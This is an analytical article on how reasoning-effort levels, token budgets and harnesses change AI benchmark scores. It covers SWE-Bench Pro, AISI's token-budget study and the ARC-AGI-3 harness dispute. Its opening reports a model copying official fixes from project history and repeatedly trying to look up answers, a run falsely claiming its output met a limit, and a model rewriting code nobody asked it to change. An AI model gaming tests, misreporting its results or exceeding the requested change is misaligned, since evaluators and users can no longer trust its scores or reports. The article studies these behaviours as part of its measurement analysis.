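Going from the lowest effort level to the highest raised scores by an average of 26 points in the original version and eight points in the corrected one. Each score comes from one run on 44 tasks, so no single row is reliable, but the gain shrank for all eight models. Rankings also changed. At xhigh, Luna was three tasks ahead of Sol in the original version and one task behind in the corrected one.

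The leak inflates top-effort scores most because finding the fix takes extra steps. At low effort, Sol usually finished its own repair and stopped. At xhigh, it kept looking for something to check the repair against, and the official fix was in the project history. Developers normally publish top-effort scores, but these are the least relevant to a customer with a new bug, whose project history contains no fix to copy.

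The 18-point drop only roughly measures Sol's dependence on copying. Sol read the fix on 33 of the 44 tasks at xhigh but solved only eight fewer without it, so it could evidently do many of them unaided. In the corrected version, it still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, and those blocked attempts may have wasted some of its effort. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. The correction also leaves some faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks in place.

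### Starting low and retrying at the top

Sun and colleagues tested an alternative to a fixed setting, which they call "naïve laddering". The model first tries a task at its lowest reasoning level. If the result fails an outside check, the model starts again at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

Whether this saves money depends on how often the cheap attempt works. Let c be the cost of a low-effort attempt, C the cost of a top-effort one, and p the share of tasks the model solves at low. The average cost of laddering is

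c + (1 − p)C,

which is less than C whenever p is greater than c/C. If low costs a quarter as much as the top level and solves 60% of tasks, laddering costs 0.25C + 0.4C = 0.65C, a saving of 35%. The real saving tends to be smaller, because the tasks that fail at low are often the ones that cost most at the top.

The median saving across the eight models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering cost less than fixed top effort for four models and more for the other four, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

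The paper also reports that laddering matched or beat the success rate of fixed top effort for every model on every benchmark. Laddering could not have done worse, because the paper reconstructs it from existing runs by keeping every low-effort success and adding the top-effort ones. It also gets two attempts at a task where the fixed setting gets one.

An appendix reports a fairer comparison on DeepSWE, with a second attempt allowed in every case. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. For GLM-5.2, the "low" results use its lowest reasoning level, which is called "high".

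| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top (laddering) | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Laddering solves fewer tasks than two attempts at top effort, by three points for Sol and more than 13 for Luna, but it costs 10% to 38% less. That trade is reasonable for many users, but the main comparison wrongly suggests that laddering has no drawback.

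Laddering looks better if the user's time counts. Sun and colleagues define the full cost of a run as

API cost + wN/(3600r),

where N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is the average US hourly wage of $33.54. At xhigh, one of Sol's always-solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks costs $1.24 in API charges and $4.62 once the calculation includes about six minutes of waiting. On Terminal-Bench, counting the wait raises laddering's saving for Sol from 17.4% to 26.3%. The calculation assumes that the user sits idle while the model works. People who do something else in the meantime lose less.

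Laddering's biggest weakness is that it requires a way to check each result. The study used the benchmark's own grader to decide whether to retry. A programmer with a thorough set of tests has something similar, but most people who ask a model for a legal memo or a market summary do not. If they have to check each result by reading it closely, their time may cost more than the tokens they save.

Models can't reliably judge how much effort a task needs or whether they have completed it correctly. On one Terminal-Bench task, Sol's top-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it did not. When models were asked to choose their own effort level from the task description, their choices had no consistent advantage over random ones.

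### When more effort helps, does nothing or hurts

The DeepSWE table also contains the paper's best evidence for high effort. Luna solves 2.8% of the tasks with two attempts at low effort and 70.6% with two at xhigh. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, and the tasks are long and hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute have also found gains from larger token budgets. A similar jump appears in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for the right sequence of tools. In the harder version of its tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at the lowest effort level tested and 90% at the highest.

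Switching reasoning on also produces large gains. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can point to the right spot on a screenshot, such as the edge of a spreadsheet column. Across 1,500 examples, Luna scored 51.6% with reasoning disabled, 70.8% at low and 72.7% at medium. Sol scored 67.5%, 77.3% and 77.7% at the same settings. For both models, nearly all of the gain came between disabled and low.

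More effort cannot raise a score that is already at its ceiling. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks, and its score on each task was the same at every level. On one task it scored 29 of 31 points, missing two only because of faults in the grader, yet the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% at both high and max effort on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and a rise from 88.3% to 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

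Raising effort can also make no difference even when scores are well below the maximum. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested models on deciding whether 200 proofs deserved a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default and high settings, though the default run cost $7.07 and the high run cost $28.61. Only ten of its decisions changed between the two settings, and the changes cancelled out. With so few changes, a true difference of more than about three points is unlikely.

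The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently in the same study. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at xhigh. A judge that marked every proof in that sample as failing would have scored 68.5%, only slightly below the model at minimal effort. Grayzel concludes that effort is a "model-specific lever". The two models may have differed because Gemini already used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof by default.

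Two broader studies found less benefit from higher effort. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim, but the 21 include ties.

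Even without ties, 21 of 36 is close to the 18 expected if effort had no effect. The comparison was also a weak test of high effort, because three of the four models were Claude models from 2025, for which "high" allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. In Grayzel's study, Gemini used about 10,400 on each proof at high. The result suggests that a small amount of extra reasoning did little for those models, but it provides little evidence about what xhigh does for current ones.

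In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis and colleagues ran three models ten times at each of several effort levels. Token use rose steadily with effort, but the differences in quality were too small to separate from the variation between runs, and the results did not become more consistent. Ten runs may be too few to detect a modest gain. The benchmark mostly uses questions and short problems rather than long agentic tasks, so it does not contradict the large gains on DeepSWE.

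Real drops in score from higher effort are rarer, and the convincing cases have a visible cause. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Some of the tasks test whether an agent notices a problem in a shared workspace that nobody has been assigned to fix. On 28 such tasks, all of which it could solve when working alone, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It worked mainly on its own assignment and read less of the workspace where the problem was.

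On PointerBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse at low effort than with reasoning off. It got 22 questions right that it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 49 that it had got right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This may be partly because the evaluators capped the length of each response and did not retry any that hit the cap. At medium effort, where they also limited the reasoning itself, the model did better than with reasoning off.

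Claude Opus 5 has a different problem on FrontierCode, which Cognition designed to measure code quality as well as correctness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* cites Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of the benchmark's developers, who explains that at higher effort Opus 5 tends to rewrite code around the part it was asked to fix, and that FrontierCode counts unrequested changes as errors. In one example, the model fixed a bug at low effort by changing a single character, while at xhigh it fixed the same bug and also reworked 34 lines of surrounding code.

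LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which cites Anthropic's system card, lists Opus 5's score as 53.4% at medium effort. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark reports each model's results at its best-performing effort level, so Opus 5 presumably did no better at higher levels. GPT-6 Astra got almost the same score at max effort. A maintainer reviewing a small fix would probably reject the extra rewriting, while the owner of a neglected program might be glad of it.

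The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two other coding benchmarks. Lee's explanation may not apply to those results, and drops this small could be noise.

Even developers can misreport which effort level works best. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the level at which the model had done best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from max to high. The leaderboard described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* runs every model at maximum effort, which will underrate any model that does its best work at a lower setting, as Opus 5 does on FrontierCode.

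## The UK AI Security Institute's test of larger token budgets

A published score can also be too low if the evaluator stopped the model before it finished. *AutoDataBench* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can write new versions of existing tasks at a suitable difficulty for a particular model. An agent can only learn how hard its draft is by running that model on it, which takes time. When the researchers raised the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours, Kimi K3's average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Its scores improved most on the group of tasks where it had been weakest, which changed the order of the groups.

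McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In June 2026 they reported large gains from bigger token budgets on some benchmarks and almost none on others.

### How the study worked

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers ran them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and two benchmarks without tools, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians). They also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought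 the total to 12 models.

The test varied how long a run could go on and kept effort settings fixed at high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's. Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary.

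The model could also submit up to 999 answers. After each one, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. If three or more answers in a row were essentially the same, a second model ended the run.

Each model ran ten times on every task. In five runs, it received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer.

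### Success curves and plateaus

For each successful run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The success curve gives the share of runs that had succeeded by each point:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t).

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens used by the first success. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 once the budget t is large enough to include that success. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there sᵢ is the run's best score.)

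Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens, and two fail. The model's success rate is 20% with a budget of 200,000 tokens, 40% with 1 million and 60% with 10 million. An evaluator who stops every run at 1 million tokens would report 40%.

This is why fixed-budget scores can be called lower bounds. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of the work, argues that if the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the model could have scored higher with more tokens. If the curve has flattened, a larger budget probably wouldn't help, though a different harness still might.

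To tell the two apart, McFadyen and colleagues measured growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate and "cap" is the largest budget tested. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau.

A curve needs very few late successes to count as rising, because the threshold of one point per tenfold increase in budget is only 0.3 points per doubling. On Terminal-Bench, each model made 430 runs with feedback and 430 without, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put either curve above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs of each kind, one success is enough. By this measure, all six models' scores were still rising on Terminal-Bench. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model levelled off within the usual budget.

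The reason a run ended also helps show whether more tokens would have made a difference. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so more tokens would have made little difference. On Terminal-Bench, more than a third of unsuccessful runs used up the whole budget, and some of those might have succeeded with a larger one.

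### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use. Where that level is a range, the starting point is the top of the range. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget to put the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
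|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain looks small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%. Its scores grew with budget at a rate closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's, although this estimate is very rough because it covers such a small range of budgets. HealthBench's scores hardly moved, even though its budget rose 625-fold.

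In its own account, AISI reports a much larger figure for software: raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%. The figures differ because they start from different budgets. Published evaluations of Terminal-Bench use between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, so most of that improvement lies within the range evaluators already use, though an evaluator at the bottom of the range would miss it.

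The FrontierMath result is the least reliable. The study used only the 12 public problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen these problems in training.

The "usual" budgets for the two coding benchmarks are also estimates. Their leaderboards limit time or the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budgets from the number of tokens their own models had used when they reached those limits. They also checked 61 sources of published scores, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit. Readers of those scores can't tell whether the model had finished or had run out of tokens.

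### Why newer models gain more

AISI concludes that newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones. The evidence is clear on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, where newer models' scores also rose more steeply with added tokens once the models began to succeed. On the other three benchmarks in this comparison, the link between release date and how steeply scores rose was weak or absent.

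McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Most of the improvement came from reach and reliability. In the study's regressions, reach on tasks of average difficulty rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on Terminal-Bench and less than four on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

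Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a third fewer tokens than the oldest on Terminal-Bench and about a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models can solve harder tasks, which could hide some of the savings, but results were similar wherever the researchers could compare models only on tasks that all of them could solve.

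A small token budget hides improvement on harder tasks, because these tend to need more tokens. Suppose an older model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, each within 1 million tokens. A newer model solves the same 50 with the same number of tokens, plus 20 harder ones that take 5 million tokens each. With a budget of 1 million tokens per task, both models score 50%. With 10 million, the newer model scores 70% and the older one still scores 50%.

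AISI found a related pattern in its own cybersecurity tasks and in software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. An agent typically uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

On the 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million or more. AISI estimated that the best models could maintain an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human up to roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

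Although newer models score higher on average, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A buyer whose work resembles those tasks could get worse results by upgrading, whatever the token budget.

HealthBench's curves may be flat because of the benchmark itself. Newer models scored hardly any higher on it than older ones, even with the largest budget. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the remaining differences between their scores are increasingly due to random error. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by only 0.4 points on HealthBench but by 8.7 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work. The flat curves are therefore weak evidence that extra tokens don't improve medical answers.

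### What a user would get

A success curve counts a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first submission was right in about 24% of runs, and at least one submission was right in about 42%. The models needed about a dozen submissions to achieve most of that gain. A user without the answer key would have to work out which submission was right.

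The researchers therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. That result must be for the last submission, since allowing more than one had raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 12.7 points in these runs. A programmer who lets the model keep revising and takes its final version would get most or all of the benefit.

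McFadyen and colleagues say their findings on larger budgets held under all three scoring rules. This supports the claim that budgets matter, but the published curves still show higher scores than a user would get from a single answer. In a small pilot, using a model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

Outside tests, models are also rarely told whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told and nine when it was not. On Terminal-Bench, models with this feedback made 90% of their gain from resubmitting by the fifth attempt, but without it they needed up to 14 attempts. As with laddering, the full benefit of resubmitting depends on having a way to check each answer.

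Counting the best of several submissions has a further problem on HealthBench, because the grader was a small, error-prone model. The differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The paper argues that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but this holds only for averages, since taking the maximum favors answers that were graded too high. The paper's analysis of repeated attempts counts a score of 0.38 as success. If errors of this size were normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the inflation is probably smaller, but some of HealthBench's 14-point gain from resubmitting may be grading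 error.

A user can also split a fixed budget across several short runs instead of spending it on one long run. Splitting the largest budget into ten runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose by only three points, and the three newest models did worse than with one long run. This suggests that hard mathematics needs long uninterrupted runs and that newer models make better use of them.

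### Which point on the curve matters

As with effort settings, safety evaluators want results at large token budgets because attackers can use them, while most users work with small ones. AISI adds that falling prices will let more people afford budgets that are prohibitive today. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers its August update, OpenAI reports testing whether the models produce forbidden content at their lowest reasoning settings, to match "the vast majority of usage". It tested for dangerous capabilities at maximum effort.

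A buyer wants the point where more spending stops being worth it. METR (2026) expresses this as a score adjusted for expenditure, in which each model gets the budget that offers the best trade-off between results and cost. In a simple version, a solved task is worth V dollars and spending x dollars gives a success rate s(x), so the buyer should choose x to maximise

V · s(x) − x.

If each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points to the success rate, the best amount to spend on a task worth V is 0.1V/ln 10, or about 4% of its value. That is about $2.20 for a $50 task and $217 for a $5,000 task. A buyer with the $50 task should stop early even though the curve is still rising, so a score from the top of the curve describes performance that this buyer has no good reason to pay for.

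Buyers can't control their spending exactly either. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, found that the same model can use very different numbers of tokens each time it answers the same question, even when all its answers are right.

In June 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called for developers to plot scores against test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety. He also proposed that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic use with large amounts of compute.

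OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, dated 26 June, shows performance as curves across effort levels instead of single scores. In July, METR cited Brown's criticism and agreed with it for tasks where performance keeps rising at high spending. Where the curve flattens early, METR thinks one score at a reasonable budget is enough for most purposes. By that standard, one score would be enough for SWE-Bench Pro at 16 million tokens but not for FrontierMath at 1 million.

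Some systems keep improving as their budget grows, with no obvious point at which to stop testing. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Accuracy may never level off during a test, and an evaluator who stops before it does has to choose a limit and publish it.

McFadyen and colleagues obtained results for small budgets by checking how far long runs had got at earlier points. METR points out that this gives the same results as separate short runs only if the agent works the same way in both. A model that knows it has a large budget might start differently, as a person would with a week rather than a day to finish a job. A buyer who plans to use 1 million tokens per task would get a more reliable estimate from runs with that limit.

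## ARC-AGI-3: one model scored under two harnesses

The harness also determines how much a model can still see of its earlier work during a long run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% under a harness that deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and 99.9% under one that kept it. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had disagreed since July 2026 about which kind of harness gives the fairer score.

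### How ARC Prize scores the games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover them by trying things. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

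The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's credit for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a capped bonus for beating the human figure. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

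A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 40% of the games. A model that completes every level using 1.5 times as many actions as people do scores 44%. One that matches people on the first three of five levels and fails the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and it reserves another 55 for its annual competition.

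Scores on different sets are not comparable, and it isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The technical paper, from April 2026, describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set under the official harness.

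### OpenAI's objection in July

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, often had the right idea but failed to build on it. In one game, it noticed that objects moved in mirror image, but went back to wondering whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness in the model.

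GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. The full test at max effort cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol did so badly, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. After examining some of Sol's attempts, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) on 29 July, blaming much of the model's confusion on the official harness.

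That harness kept a record of the model's moves and visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after each move. Suppose a model uses several thousand tokens to work out that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, then replies with a keypress and a brief note. On its next move it can see the keypress, the note and the new grid, but not the rest of its plan, so it has to work out much of the game again. Claude Code users had a similar problem in the spring, when a bug deleted old reasoning at every turn.

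The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves as well as the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the private reasoning between moves. When the record grew too long, the harness summarised the older part instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls "compaction". Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester scored 48%.

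OpenAI tested its own model on the public set of games. Any developer can study these games, so ARC Prize excludes scores on them from its official leaderboard. But OpenAI used the same model and games in both conditions, so prior familiarity with the games is unlikely to explain the difference. The post doesn't include a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from the summaries.

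The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. We can't tell from these scores which model is better, because Sol was scored on the public games using OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's result was the official score.

### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standard approach with no provider-specific settings, to keep model comparisons fair. Its technical paper had already given a reason to distrust special harnesses. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. When a harness contains its designer's knowledge of particular games, the score partly measures that knowledge.

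OpenAI's two settings contain no such knowledge. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted this distinction in his response, The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

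The official comparison may also have been uneven. The Decoder asked whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, using the "same" harness put Sol at a disadvantage to Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched the model. It reports results on the semi-private set under both harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface shared by all models. Under it, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features for managing a long run, which for Astra preserve its private reasoning and compact older parts of the record. The table rounds each run's cost to the nearest $100.

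| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off under the Provider Adapter than at max effort under the Standard harness.

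Effort made a large difference only under the Standard harness. Lost memory probably explains much of this. A model that has to reconstruct the game on every move needs a lot of reasoning each time, and at low effort it may stop before it has recovered its plan. If it keeps its reasoning instead, it can work out a rule once and then apply it. The Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that higher effort could barely raise them, so effort might matter under that harness too if the games were harder.

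ARC Prize runs each test only once, and each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 1.3 points higher at high effort than at max. That difference is less than the value of one game, so it doesn't show which setting is better.

The gap between none and low under the Standard harness is harder to dismiss. The model scored nearly 18 points higher at none, and the standard error of that difference is at most about eight points if the two runs are independent. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. At none, the model may write more of its working in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low it does that work in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. Under the Provider Adapter, which keeps both, the model scored slightly lower at none than at low. Comparing the length of the model's visible replies at each setting would help test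 this explanation.

Surprisingly, max effort was the cheapest setting under both harnesses, whereas in the tests by Sun and colleagues, higher effort usually made a solved task more expensive. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but its rules may. Each action requires at least one paid model call, and ARC Prize stops a run only when the model has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, so a run at lower effort could cost more if it takes more actions.

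If people complete a level in 40 actions, Astra might finish it in 20, because at max effort under the Provider Adapter it used about half as many actions as people on average. A model that fails to solve the level could continue to 200 actions. Even if each of its calls cost a quarter as much as Astra's, its failed attempt would cost 2.5 times as much as Astra's successful one.

Failing early can also make a run cost less, because the levels come in order and ARC Prize doesn't pay for any levels after the one where it stops the run. This may be why low effort cost less than medium under the Standard harness, where it scored much lower.

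Lost memory makes the model use more tokens and time even when it succeeds. ARC Prize compared 167 combinations of game and effort level, from the public and semi-private sets, that Astra solved under both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

Astra cost about $475 per game at max effort under the Standard harness, and its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single semi-private run.

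### The score on OpenAI's launch page

OpenAI's launch page for Astra gave the 99.9% score near the top. The results table listed it beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI stated in a footnote that it had run Astra on its own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote did not mention the 62.7% score or that the other two models had used a different harness.

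Many readers missed the difference between the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology site's launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Under the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

A fair comparison would need Sol's score on the same games under OpenAI's harness. Hacker News commenter intenex quoted the launch page as giving an estimate of about 30% for Sol, but the footnote described above contains no such estimate. If the quotation is accurate, Astra's lead under OpenAI's harness was about 70 points, compared with the 92 points the table implied.

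*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the headline score also changed shortly before publication, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9%. OpenAI described such adjustments as normal checking. ARC Prize's table suggests that OpenAI switched effort levels, since Astra's Provider Adapter score is 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so it used the luckier of two nearly identical results.

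### What each harness measures

ARC Prize now reports both conditions and has said it will label them clearly. It says the Standard harness tests how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

The best argument for the Standard harness is that everyone can see what the model had to work with. The harness provides all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. That is a real skill, and Astra was good at it. ARC Prize found its notes more precise and compact than those of other models. In one game they included "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and what the player was carrying. A shared interface also prevents a company from gaining points through better memory software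 and then attributing them to a better model.

OpenAI's case rests on how people use its models. It trains them to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes this reasoning measures a condition most users of those products never encounter. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's approach, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

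For someone choosing a model to use in ChatGPT or Codex, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant. A company that builds its own software around several providers' models may have a setup closer to the Standard condition, especially if its software discards reasoning between calls. The company could also change its software to retain reasoning and use compaction, as OpenAI advises developers to do. Astra's results suggest that this can raise scores more than any change in the effort setting.

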